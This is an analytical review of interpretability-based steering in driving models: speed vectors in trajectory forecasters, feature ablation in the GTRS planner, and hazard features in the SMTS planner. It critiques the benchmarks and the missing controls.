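An engineer who wants forecasts 20% slower needs to know which τ to use. Taş and Wagner therefore vary τ and plot the percentage change in forecast speed, up to 50% in either direction. With the SAE-based vector, τ nearly equals the percentage change, so τ = −50 reduces speed by roughly 50%.

Two main measures summarise such curves. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope. R² is also 1 for a perfect fit, but here it drops when the scale of τ differs from the percentage change, and it can be negative. One vector, built with a different kind of autoencoder, has a Pearson correlation of 0.991 but an R² of −0.057, because its useful values of τ are about 100 times smaller. An engineer could fix that by multiplying the vector by a constant, so the Pearson correlation is the better guide to how evenly the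 edit works.

| How they built the speed vector | Pearson | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, PCA only | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| Waymo, with SAE | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| Waymo, with SAE, activations from the first module | 0.959 | 0.654 |
| Waymo, with SAE, "slow" redefined as 25–50 km/h | 0.355 | −0.734 |
| Argoverse 2, PCA only | 0.877 | 0.275 |

The SAE adds little, because predicted speed already changes almost linearly with the strength of the plain vector. The choice of slow examples matters far more. When Taş and Wagner took the slow examples from the 25–50 km/h range and kept the fast ones above 50 km/h, the vector no longer controlled speed reliably. Lowering the threshold for "fast" instead did not cause this problem.

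The calibration describes the dataset as a whole. An average reduction of 50% could mean 50% in every scene, or 80% in some scenes and 20% in others, and Taş and Wagner do not report the spread. They also do not report a control that steers in a random direction, although that would be unlikely to produce such an even response.

### The same recipe on Argoverse 2

For the last row of the table, Taş and Wagner trained a second forecaster on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded traffic, and built a new vector from that model's activations. The result therefore concerns whether the method works on another dataset. They report no test of the Waymo vector on Argoverse 2 scenes, so the row does not show whether that vector loses accuracy on new data.

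The recipe produced a new vector that could not reduce forecast speed by more than 3% at any strength, so it would be useless for matching slower traffic. Taş and Wagner had already changed the recipe to pair low speeds with moderate ones, because pairing low with high "did not yield good results". Only 4% of the Argoverse 2 examples fall in the high-speed class, compared with 13% on Waymo, and about half of the road users are stationary.

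The paper's explanation is that the Argoverse 2 model separates fast from slow less clearly. A simple classifier that predicts the speed class from the activations is right 94.5% of the time for the Waymo model but 75.3% for the Argoverse 2 model. Measuring this accuracy before trying any edit may therefore be a useful check. With only two models, however, it is hard to separate the effect of clear classes from the effects of other differences between the datasets.

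### The halved-speed test

Taş and Wagner describe their main test as "zero-shot generalization", meaning that the edited model works on a new kind of data without further training. They have in mind places where people drive more slowly than in the training data. To simulate this, they take the first half of each road user's true future path in the Waymo validation recordings and stretch it over the full eight seconds, so that everyone travels at about half speed.

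They then read the required strength, τ = −50, off the calibration curve and also try −30 and −70. The displacement errors below are the distances between the forecast and true positions for the best of the six forecasts, either averaged over the path or taken at its end. The overlap rate is how often forecast paths collide with other road users.

| Edit | Average displacement error | Final displacement error | Overlap rate | Miss rate |
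|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.271 | 4.617 | 0.220 | 0.580 |
| τ = −30 | 1.685 | 2.870 | 0.179 | 0.224 |
| τ = −50 | 1.174 | 1.798 | 0.174 | 0.236 |
| τ = −70 | 1.808 | 2.035 | 0.189 | 0.302 |

The edit removes nearly two thirds of the average error. The setting does not have to be precise, since both −30 and −70 work much better than no edit. The model was not trained on the validation scenes, so the result is good evidence that the edit transfers to new inputs.

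The test with halved speeds is much weaker evidence of transfer to a new setting. Only speed changed, which is the quantity the vector controls, and Taş and Wagner chose −50 knowing they had halved the speeds. An engineer in a new city would have to estimate the difference in speed from local recordings, and drivers there might also leave different gaps or turn differently.

The alteration is also artificial, which favours the edit. It leaves past motion unchanged, so a car that has been travelling at 50 km/h drops to 25 km/h when the forecast begins. The drop does not show in the input, so the forecaster is bound to predict too long a path. Real slow drivers would already be slow in the recorded past, which an ordinary forecaster could take into account. The error of 3.271 without the edit therefore probably overstates the problem slower traffic would cause.

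A simpler correction should work even better. Without changing the activations, the engineer could keep the first half of each forecast path and stretch it over eight seconds, as Taş and Wagner did with the recordings. The remaining error would be the model's ordinary error over its first four seconds. Wagner reports an ordinary average error of 0.90 metres over the full eight seconds for RedMotion, the forecaster in this test, and forecasts are more accurate early on. The steered model's error of 1.174 metres is higher, even though the paths it has to predict are only half as long. Taş and Wagner do not compare steering with this correction, though the comparison would help anyone deciding whether to steer.

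### Angles between the concept vectors

Taş and Wagner built three other vectors in the same way: from decelerating to accelerating, from turning left to turning right, and from pedestrian to vehicle. Two unrelated directions in a 128-dimensional space are normally close to 90° apart, but the angles between the plain PCA vectors are far from 90°.

| | Acceleration | Left to right | Pedestrian to vehicle |
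|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 11.5° | 122.6° | 10.9° |
| Acceleration | | 126.8° | 6.8° |
| Left to right | | | 128.7° |

The speed and acceleration vectors are 11.5° apart, so a step of length 1 along the speed vector also moves about 0.98 (cos 11.5°) along the acceleration vector. The same step moves about 0.98 along the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector. Refining the vectors with the SAE reduces the angle between speed and acceleration to 9.5° and the angle between speed and pedestrian-to-vehicle to 7.8°.

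Taş and Wagner expected this similarity because accelerating and being a vehicle are both associated with faster motion. That is a reasonable description of traffic, but the similarity means that an engineer who adds "speed" makes almost the same edit as one who adds "vehicle". Subtracting the vehicle component from the speed vector would leave a remainder only about 0.19 times the original length (sin 10.9°), and may remove most of what makes the speed vector work.

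One likely cause is that the examples mix speed with road-user type. Pedestrians in the Waymo data average about 1.5 metres per second, or 5 km/h, so practically all of them are in the slow group and none are in the fast one. Unless the pairs match road users of the same type, the subtraction captures differences in both speed and type, just as the toy pedestrian vector picked up slow traffic. The failed vector in the calibration table fits this explanation, since its slow group of 25–50 km/h contains almost no pedestrians. It could also have failed because 40 and 60 km/h are too similar for a clear contrast.

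PCA may also contribute. A covariance matrix describes how the differences vary around their average, but it leaves out the average. Taken literally, Wagner's formula would therefore find the direction in which road users vary most within the fast and slow groups, rather than the direction from slow to fast. Several concepts could easily share such a direction. Taş and Wagner checked that their features were not highly correlated in the data, which makes this second explanation somewhat more plausible.

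The left-to-right vector also overlaps with the speed vector. The angle between them is 122.6°, which gives an overlap of −0.54, so a push to the right includes a push about half as large towards slow. In an example from Argoverse 2, a strong push to the right brings a left-turning car to a standstill, while a push to the left speeds it up. Taş and Wagner suggest that the rightward edit cancels the left turn in the car's past motion, so the model represents the car as stationary. If the angles in that model are similar, a simpler explanation is that the edit slowed the car directly.

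None of these angles proves that adding the speed vector changes the other concepts, because the later layers might respond mainly to the small part in which the vectors differ. Taş and Wagner do not report testing this. Their classifiers identify the type of road user from the Waymo model's activations almost without error, so they could have added the speed vector to a pedestrian's activation and checked whether the classifier now classified it as a vehicle.

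### Pedestrians, parked cars and very strong edits

The demonstration in *FutureMotion*, the code repository of the KIT-MRT research group, applies the speed vector to every road user in a scene. At τ = −100, almost all of them stop. At τ = 85, even the stationary ones start to move, but the pedestrian no longer gets faster. The group suspects the model has learned an upper limit for walking speed.

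The calibration curve does not apply to stationary road users. A 50% increase on a speed of zero is still zero, so a true percentage increase would leave a parked car where it is. But the vector makes the same change to each activation regardless of what the road user is doing, so the model can forecast that a parked car will pull out. A planner that relied on these forecasts might brake for parked cars.

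Wagner later tested a wider range of strengths τ, from −200 to 200, separately for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The test measures jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes, and tortuosity, the length of a path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. At τ = 60 both roughly match real traffic, and they level off at higher τ. At τ = −200 pedestrian paths become very winding, with a tortuosity above 2. Wagner considers such paths unrealistic, since even a U-turn has a tortuosity of only about 1.6.

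That comparison is not clear-cut, because the real pedestrians in the dataset average 1.87. Someone shuffling about on one spot has a high ratio because they cover some ground but end up almost where they started. The strongest slowing edit may produce forecasts of similar movement. Wagner recommends computing jerk and tortuosity for every forecast made while an edit is active. These checks would catch contorted paths but miss a smooth forecast at the wrong speed.

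In the group's next forecaster, *RetroMotion*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2025) edit predicted paths instead of activations. The model first predicts a path for each road user separately, then adjusts these paths to one another and to the road in a second stage. To give an instruction, the researchers overwrite part of a first-stage path. For "turn left", they replace its last four seconds with a quarter circle, scaled to the road user's current speed. Because the edit specifies positions in metres, there is no need to check which other concepts it contains.

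On Argoverse 2, the quarter circles for a left turn stayed on the road 64% of the time. The second stage raised this to 85%, partly by not following the instruction. In one example, it reversed the instruction for a car that had no left turn available. A more specific instruction had a modest effect. Overwriting the last second of all six paths with the road user's true final positions reduced the error at the end of the forecast by only 12%, from 2.45 to 2.16.

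## Switching off three features in a driving planner

Motzkus and Bernhard edited a planner directly, whereas a change to a traffic forecast affects the car only through the planner that uses it. They set three SAE features to zero in GTRS, an end-to-end driving model, and its score on a common driving test rose from 0.496 to 0.593 without retraining. The planner stayed on the road more often and had fewer collisions, but covered less distance.

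### How GTRS chooses a path

*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GTRS, a planner that rates ready-made paths. The full version starts with a fixed library of 8,192 paths and adds 100 that a second network generates for the current scene. It predicts several scores for each path from the camera images. Each score comes from a separate output, called a head, that covers one rule or aim, such as avoiding collisions or making progress. GTRS combines the scores and selects the path with the best total. An ensemble of six versions won the NAVSIM v2 Challenge, a competition for driving planners.

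The heads learn to predict the parts of the score that the competition used, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it for a single scene as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The four factors in front are penalties: no at-fault collisions (NC), drivable-area compliance (DAC), driving-direction compliance (DDC) and traffic-light compliance (TLC). If the car leaves the drivable area at any point, DAC is 0 and so is the whole score. The bracket is a weighted average of ego progress (EP), lane keeping (LK), two measures of comfort (HC and EC) and time to collision (TTC), which checks the safety margin. Ego progress is the distance covered as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover. The planner does not lose points for breaking a rule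 that the human driver also broke in the same scene.

These weights penalize caution only lightly. A path that breaks no rule but makes no progress can still score 11/16, or about 0.69, while a path that makes full progress but briefly leaves the road scores 0.

### Choosing the features

Motzkus and Bernhard placed their SAE directly before the heads, where GTRS has a separate activation for each candidate path. The paths already exist at this point, so an edit can change their scores, and therefore which one ranks highest, but it cannot reshape a path to avoid an obstacle.

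The SAE has 256 features and allows 64 to be active for any one path. Motzkus and Bernhard labelled features from their top-activating scenes and grouped those that tend to be active together. One group responds to intersections and lane markings, another to following other traffic, and another to straight roads. They also traced features back to the camera image to map which pixels mattered. They warn that these maps can mislead, particularly for GTRS, whose image network tends to highlight the centre of the picture regardless of the feature.

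A feature can be strongly active without raising the score of the path the planner chooses. In one scene, feature 162, which responds to yellow markings at left turns, was highly active because the car could have turned left. The feature lowered the score of the path straight ahead, but GTRS still chose that path.

To find out which features influence which heads, they first computed a quick estimate for every pair:

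influence ≈ (∂f/∂z) × (z − z̄)

Here f is the head's output, z is the feature's strength for a given path, and z̄ is its average over the dataset. If a feature is 0.5 above its average and the head's output falls by 0.2 for each unit of the feature, the estimate is −0.1. The researchers then replaced z with z̄ for the features with the largest estimates, ran the heads again and measured how much each output changed. They kept only the links that were strong relative to the strongest link for the same head.

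This analysis led them to feature 177, which had a negative influence on several heads, "suggesting potentially malicious behavior". They added features 59 and 71 because these correlate closely with 177 and also influence several heads. They then set all three to zero in every scene, whereas they had measured influence by replacing a feature with its average.

### What changed

The first column below gives the scores with the SAE inserted but unedited, and the second with the three features set to zero.

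| Measure | Unedited SAE | Three features off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Drivable-area compliance | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving-direction compliance | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 | +0.000 |
| Ego progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

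The original planner, without an SAE, scored 0.524, so the whole procedure gained 0.069. The rest of the 0.096 gain only made up for the score lost by adding the SAE.

Drivable-area compliance changed the most. Each path either passes or fails this check, and the share of scenes in which the planner left the road fell from about a quarter to about an eighth. In the examples that Motzkus and Bernhard show, the planner replaced fast, risky paths with more moderate ones that kept to the lane. They suggest that staying on the road also explains some of the reduction in collisions.

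The EPDMS formula heavily rewards this trade. Losing 0.1 of progress lowers a scene's score by at most 0.03, while a scene in which the car no longer leaves the road goes from 0 to perhaps 0.8. The averages in the table are not enough to reconstruct the total because the benchmark multiplies the parts within each scene before it averages over scenes, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out for the earlier version of the score.

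Motzkus and Bernhard write that only progress got worse, but their table omits lane keeping and both comfort measures, which make up 6 of the 16 points in the bracket. The traffic-light result is weak evidence either way, because the score was 0.999 and had almost no room to improve. Cao and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that a path gets full marks unless the car touches a zone that the benchmark labels as having a red light, so every scene without traffic lights counts as a success.

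### Did the planner need these three features removed?

None of the three features has a label. Motzkus and Bernhard chose them for their effect on the heads and do not report which scenes activate them. The experiment therefore shows that zeroing features in a planner can make it drive more cautiously, but not that they found and corrected a safety concept. Gagvani and colleagues, by contrast, raise features for stop signs or pedestrians.

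A negative influence on the heads is also an odd reason to suspect a feature. The penalty heads are supposed to give low scores to paths that break rules, so a feature that detects a kerb or an oncoming car should lower those scores. Switching off such a feature would raise the scores of dangerous paths. The improvement in the test makes it unlikely that feature 177 was mainly a hazard detector, but the selection rule alone could not have ruled that out. The results may have improved because the three features lowered the scores of moderate paths more than those of fast ones, so switching them off put the moderate paths ahead. Comparing the scores of both kinds of path before and after the edit would test this.

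The paper reports no random-feature control, which would switch off many random sets of three features of similar strength and check how often EPDMS rises by 0.096 or more. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three features out of 256, so some combinations will raise the score on a given set of scenes by luck. Luck is less of a worry here because Motzkus and Bernhard had a reason for their choice and don't describe a search through combinations. But they also don't describe using separate data to choose the features and to test the edit. NAVSIM contains several moments from the same drive, and they worry that an SAE may memorise individual drives. They held out entire drives for one of their checks on the SAE, and doing the same for the ablation would have made its result more convincing.

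Their comparison of SAE settings gives some idea of how much the score moves when nobody edits a concept. These are the five versions of the SAE type they selected, called TopK because it keeps only the k strongest features:

| Features | Active at once | Variance of the activations reproduced | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 (chosen) | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
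| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The scores vary by 0.134, more than the 0.096 gained by the ablation. They also do not follow reconstruction quality, since the planner drives worse with the 128-feature version than with the 64-feature one, even though the 128-feature version reproduces the activations better. The last version improves on the original planner by 0.028, although it only adds reconstruction error. Small disturbances just before the heads can evidently reorder the candidate paths, and sometimes the new order is better.

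Motzkus and Bernhard made the ablation comparison within a single SAE, so differences between SAEs do not explain the result, and 0.593 is still 0.041 above the best unedited version. But the spread between SAEs shows how sensitive the planner is to changes at this point, so it would help to know what ablating random features does. Motzkus and Bernhard report the ablation only for the version with 256 features, which they preferred because it had no unused features and its individual features tracked the car's speed, acceleration and route command most closely.

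It is also unclear whether the edit improved on the original planner or only repaired errors introduced by the SAE. With the unedited SAE, the planner scored 0.746 on drivable-area compliance, and the ablation raised this to 0.875. Li and colleagues report higher scores for GTRS on the competition's hard test set, at least 0.95 on the recorded scenes and about 0.89 to 0.91 on the artificial ones. Motzkus and Bernhard do not say which NAVSIM scenes they used, so the gap between these figures may come from different scenes or a different version of GTRS. They also give only the total score for the original planner, so readers cannot tell how often it left the road or how much of the 0.130 gain is an improvement on it.

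For the same reason, it would be a mistake to rank the edited planner among current planners. Its score of 0.593 is close to the 59.4 out of 100 that *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports as the best result for a planner using sensors on the hard test set, but the two scores may come from different scenes.

An engineer who wants a more cautious planner could first try changing how it weights its predicted scores, which is simpler than ablating features. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) does this with DrivoR, a planner that predicts separate scores for safety, comfort and progress and then picks a path. Tuning the weights on seven scenes after training gave a planner that did better on safety and comfort but made less progress. The ablation made much the same trade, but it required an SAE and an edit to the activations. GTRS also has separate heads, so lowering the weight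 on its progress head would be a natural comparison. If that gave the same gain, an engineer would have little reason to use the three unnamed features. The ablation would be more useful if it kept the car on the road while losing less progress.

Motzkus and Bernhard also trained SAEs for iPad, a planner that starts with a small set of paths and refines them step by step. The features helped diagnose how iPad uses its cameras. Removing the rear camera's image changed none of them, so iPad apparently doesn't use that camera. They report no ablation result for iPad and no test of the GTRS edit on another dataset. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the edit transfers beyond the scenes of one benchmark, or possibly even beyond the scenes that guided the choice of features.

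### A slower car in a four-second test

The benchmark's simulation also favours cautious planners. *NAVSIM* (2024) explains that in the original version, the planner sees the recorded scene once and commits to a path for four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along this path while everyone else repeats what they did in the recording. If the car brakes sharply, the driver behind doesn't brake or swerve in response. The collision score also ignores certain crashes that happen while the car is standing still, because they are not considered its fault.

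NAVSIM v2, which introduced the current form of EPDMS, adds a second stage. Cao and colleagues prepared artificial camera views from positions near where the human driver ended up, for instance one metre to the left or five metres further back. The planner plans again from each view, and those closest to where its first path ended count most. In this stage, other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, while pedestrians still move as recorded. (Cao and colleagues describe reacting vehicles in both stages, but NAVSIM's documentation, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, mentions them only for the second.) Some researchers compute EPDMS on the older scenes without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. Motzkus and Bernhard don't specify which procedure they followed.

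Neither version of NAVSIM lets the car continue driving from where its own decisions have taken it. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the first version as an open-loop test with better measures, and the second as a step towards a closed loop. Motzkus and Bernhard themselves call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark, yet they present the ablation as a way to improve "closed-loop behavior", which their results cannot establish.

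The benchmark is still far more informative than measuring the distance from the human driver's path. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that a reduced form of the two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in their closed-loop scores, while a single stage accounted for 70%. But these figures come from comparing many planners of very unequal quality, so they don't guarantee that a benchmark gain carries over to the closed-loop score when an edit makes one planner slower.

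*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. It compares eight planners' published results on the older NAVSIM score and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation in which other traffic reacts. The two rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90. Progress was the best single predictor of the closed-loop score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision measure. The paper describes how a car that drives slightly too slowly can miss a green light, wait through the red, and eventually run out of time. A four-second test records only the first small delay.

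Wang and colleagues' main example is SafeDrive, which had the best safety measures of the eight planners and ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the drop to its caution. However, two of the planners that overtook it, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, had made less progress on NAVSIM than SafeDrive, which weakens that explanation. The general pattern is suggestive at best, because the eight planners differ in many other ways. Still, it points to the right test for the ablation, which is to let GTRS drive whole routes with and without the three features and record the collisions, blocked junctions and time taken.

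Driving that makes less progress is not always worse. *DriveCritic* (2025) found that expert human drivers lose points for progress and lane keeping when they slow down or move over for good reasons. The edited planner should slow down near a cyclist, but it would obstruct traffic if it slowed down everywhere. The average of 0.538 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Caution does not always raise EPDMS, either. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a planner on safety rewards alone. It had few collisions but scored only 72.0 out of 100, and adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4. Slowing down could help Motzkus and Bernhard's planner more because it left the road so often. The same edit might lower the score of a planner that already stays on the road.

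### The car ahead and the traffic light

A different problem is that features with a clear label can affect more heads than the label suggests. Motzkus and Bernhard found a group of features that respond to a vehicle in front of the car. They traced the features' links to the heads, using the ten scenes that activated each feature most strongly. The features had a marked influence on all the heads, not only the collision heads.

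Most of these links are reasonable. A vehicle in front matters for progress because it limits how far the car can advance. Its position also shows where the road is drivable, and it matters for lane keeping if the planner considers overtaking. The link between feature 58 and the traffic-light head is the exception. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to queues at the lights, and the planner has apparently learned to use the vehicle in front as evidence about the signal.

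When the analysis was repeated with paths that would probably hit the vehicle in front, the features had a much stronger influence on the two collision heads, as they should. So "car ahead" is a fair description of these features, and a developer might feel safe editing them.

Suppose a developer switches off feature 58 because the planner stays too far behind slow vehicles. At a junction, a lorry partly hides the signal, which turns red just after the vehicle in front crosses the line. In this invented case, with feature 58 on, the traffic-light head starts from 1 for the path that drives on, then subtracts 0.25 for the half-hidden signal and 0.30 for the car ahead, which leaves 0.45. The path's other scores are all perfect, so its total by the EPDMS formula is also 0.45. The path that stops scores 0.69, so the car stops. With feature 58 off, the head no longer subtracts the 0.30, so driving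 on scores 0.75 and the car runs the red light.

Strengthening the feature to make the planner keep a greater distance could cause the opposite mistake. The traffic-light head would then give driving on a lower score even at a green light, and the car might stop for no reason. It is unknown which of these errors would occur in GTRS, because the exact measurement of influence records the size of the change in a head's output but not its direction.

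The benchmark might not reveal the damage. If the edit made the planner run one extra red light in every 500 scenes, average traffic-light compliance would fall by 0.002. If the edit also kept the car on the road more often, the total score could still rise by several hundredths, and a developer who looked only at the total would keep the edit.

GTRS has separate heads, so a developer could limit the edit by giving the changed activation to the progress head and the original one to the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard mention that a well-placed SAE allows such selective changes, but they do not report trying one. This would be harder in iPad because its scoring concentrates on the overall score.

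The reverse edit, which cuts only the link between feature 58 and the traffic-light head, would remove the misleading evidence but could make the planner worse at first. Where the signal is hard to see, the car in front may be the best clue available to the head, and without retraining, nothing would make the head rely more on the signal itself. Tests on red lights with an empty road ahead, where that clue is already missing, and on half-hidden signals behind another car, where the planner has so far relied on it, would show whether the edited planner still handles traffic lights correctly.

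## Traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians in a camera-based planner

The three features that Motzkus and Bernhard switched off in GTRS have no names, so it is unclear what the planner stopped reacting to. Gagvani and colleagues start from named hazards instead. They measure how each feature responds to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian painted into the image, and compare this with how much more the planner brakes when they raise the feature by hand. A feature that responds to a hazard and also increases braking probably helps make the planner brake for that hazard.

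Their planner, SMTS, builds a 384-number activation from the route command and the car's past motion, and four successive blocks then add information from the camera image. Each block has its own SAE. The results below come from the last block, just before the planner computes and rates its 50 candidate paths, so an edit there can change the paths themselves as well as their ranking, unlike the edit in GTRS.

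### Painting a hazard into the image

Gagvani and colleagues ran 1,000 recorded frames through an automatic pipeline. A detector lists the objects in a frame, a vision-language model proposes at most one change from a fixed list, and an image editor carries it out. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turns red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. For each feature, the visual response is

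x = (average change after the edit) / (the feature's standard deviation over the validation data)

In one example, turning a green light red changes the planned path from driving on to a full stop.

The image editor sometimes made mistakes. In one frame it put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the street and deleted some parked cars, so a feature that changed there may have responded to the missing cars. In another it put the pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits may distort their results, but their appendix shows examples of these failures and gives no count. It also lists as a failure an image in which the edit worked and the stop sign is clear, but the planned path barely shortens. Leaving out such images would make the link between features and braking look stronger than it is.

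Other researchers check their edits more strictly. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two annotators inspected every edited image, including 400 with an inserted pedestrian, to confirm that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint had not changed. They rejected 1.82% of the edits. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three object-removal tools and chose one that also erases shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded images that still showed traces of a removed object, such as the red glare of a car's tail lights.

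Even a perfect image edit needs a control. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from images given to six driving models, and also darkened the same images to look like night. Darkening should not change the correct path, so it shows how much a model reacts to any large change in the image. In all six models, darkening moved the planned path further on average than removing the pedestrians did. Darkening is the image equivalent of a random-direction control, and Gagvani and colleagues have no similar control. They could, for example, have used the same editor to repaint a shop front and checked whether the "pedestrian" features changed anyway.

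### Raising one feature at a time

For the second measurement, Gagvani and colleagues raise one feature at a time, at strengths α of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. They measure braking as

β = average of max(0, −a) over the planned path

where a is the planned acceleration at each step. The effect of a feature is the change in β between α = 0 and α = 2, divided by the standard deviation of β across the validation data.

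Their abstract describes the results of such edits as "predictable, monotonic changes". For each of three outputs, the table shows the feature with the best overall score. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between edit strength and output. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the output clearly moves in the feature's usual direction.

| Output | Feature | Effect, in standard deviations | Monotonicity | Consistent scenes |
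|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | +0.72 | 0.94 | 100% |
| Sideways displacement | 326 | +0.43 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Curvature of the path | 118 | +0.47 | 0.51 | 64% |

The description fits the first two features well and the third rather poorly. To rank all the features, Gagvani and colleagues multiply four quantities: the size of the effect, its monotonicity, its consistency, and its selectivity, which is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on the output in question. For feature 137 the score is

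0.715 × 0.941 × 1.000 × 0.715 = 0.481

Of the 384 features, 340 are active in at least one validation frame. Of these, 254 score above 0.01 and 68 (20%) score above 0.1. Both counts include features that control outputs other than braking. The 0.01 threshold is easy to pass. For example, a feature with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, monotonicity and consistency of 0.8 each, and selectivity of 0.2 scores 0.013.

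An orderly response is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because doubling the strength of a small edit roughly doubles its effect along almost any direction, including a meaningless one. The consistency figure is more informative because an arbitrary direction might increase braking in one scene and reduce it in another. The paper reports no random-direction control, so how often that happens in this planner is unknown. Other researchers could run such a control, because *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the code and the four SAEs as publicly available.

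The choice of scenes matters too. Gagvani and colleagues tested each feature on the 64 validation frames in which it is naturally most active. They also picked the best features by their scores on these frames and did not confirm the choice on a second set. The 64 frames may also represent very few situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Waymo recordings used here, reports 479 validation clips filmed at ten frames a second. The 106,360 validation frames therefore average more than 200 per clip, and 64 neighbouring frames last 6.4 seconds.

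An engineer would most want to raise a pedestrian feature when the planner has missed a pedestrian, but the sweep doesn't cover those scenes, where the feature is presumably weak or inactive. It also doesn't show whether lowering a feature would stop the car from braking unnecessarily, because Gagvani and colleagues tested only increases. They warn against assuming that a decrease has the opposite effect.

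Tao and colleagues' result has a similar limit. They studied another kind of driving model, which also predicts how the scene will develop, and prevented simulated collisions in two scenes by editing small groups of related features. However, they had selected both scenes from the data they used for fitting, so the result doesn't show whether such edits would work in other scenes.

### How well the two measurements agree

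Gagvani and colleagues then took the features that responded most to each of the three edits and compared their visual responses with their effects on braking. Raising a feature should increase braking if a red light makes the feature rise, and reduce braking if a red light makes it fall. The signs matched in 61% of cases. The correlation between the size of the visual response and the size of the braking effect was 0.172.

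Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the two measurements have in common:

0.172² ≈ 0.03

A feature's response to the painted hazard explains about 3% of the variation in how much that feature changes braking. An engineer who picked ten features because they respond to a painted pedestrian could expect about four of them to change braking in the wrong direction. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment "consistently positive" but concede that some visually responsive features "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

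Even 61% may overstate the agreement, because chance agreement is not necessarily 50%. Suppose 70% of the selected features rise when a hazard appears and 70% of them increase braking when raised, with no connection between the two. The signs would still match in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. The comparison also favoured agreement because it used the most responsive features, and Gagvani and colleagues say they concentrated on edits that should make the car stop because the link between image and behaviour is strongest there.

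These figures are compatible with the good scores of feature 137, because an engineer who has tried a feature on a set of scenes may well be able to predict its effect on similar scenes. The low correlation means, however, that the engineer can't predict the effect from what the feature responds to in the image, which is the information a label such as "pedestrian" is supposed to give. Feature 137, for example, belongs to a group of features that tend to be active together, and the frames that activate this group most strongly show fast driving on a straight route. This grouping gives no reason to call feature 137 a hazard feature, even though it is the best braking control in the network.

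A feature's correlation with braking in ordinary driving predicts its effect on braking somewhat better. For each of the 270 features active in at least 64 frames, Gagvani and colleagues correlated the feature's activity with the planner's braking on unedited images, then compared the result with the effect of raising the feature. The two measures had a correlation of 0.434, which accounts for about 19% of the variance, but their signs matched in only 57% of cases. For curvature, the signs matched in 40%, so an engineer who raised a feature because it accompanies sharp turns would straighten the path more often than not.

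### Route and past motion outweigh the image

The agreement may be weak because the features mostly represent things other than hazards. Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 frames through the planner six times, once for each combination of three route commands (straight, left, right) and two past motions (standing still, or driving steadily at about 21 km/h). They calculated how much of the variation in the features comes from each input.

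| Source | Share of feature variance |
|---|---|
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route command and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The combinations capture effects that depend on more than one input. For instance, a person on the left-hand crossing may matter only if the car is about to turn left. The shares that involve the image add up to about 33%, and route and past motion account for the other 67% without the image.

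This planner gets information about hazards only from the camera image, and the image's contribution to the activation also covers road layout, weather, buildings and everything else the camera records. An engineer who raises a feature that responds to pedestrians may therefore also raise "turning left" or "driving slowly", much as the toy pedestrian vector included slow traffic. Choosing frames more carefully could remove the mixture in the toy case, but it might not here, because the activation starts from route and motion, and image information is added afterwards.

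However, the percentages don't measure what matters for safety, partly because they depend on the chosen inputs. Comparing a stationary car with one moving at 21 km/h gives past motion a large share, but comparing 20 with 21 km/h would have given it almost none. Rare features also contribute little to the total variance, so a feature active in one frame in a thousand could hardly affect the percentages even if it makes the car stop for a child. Gagvani and colleagues found 125 features that are active in fewer than 0.5% of frames and left them out of their search for groups, but these could easily include features for unusual hazards.

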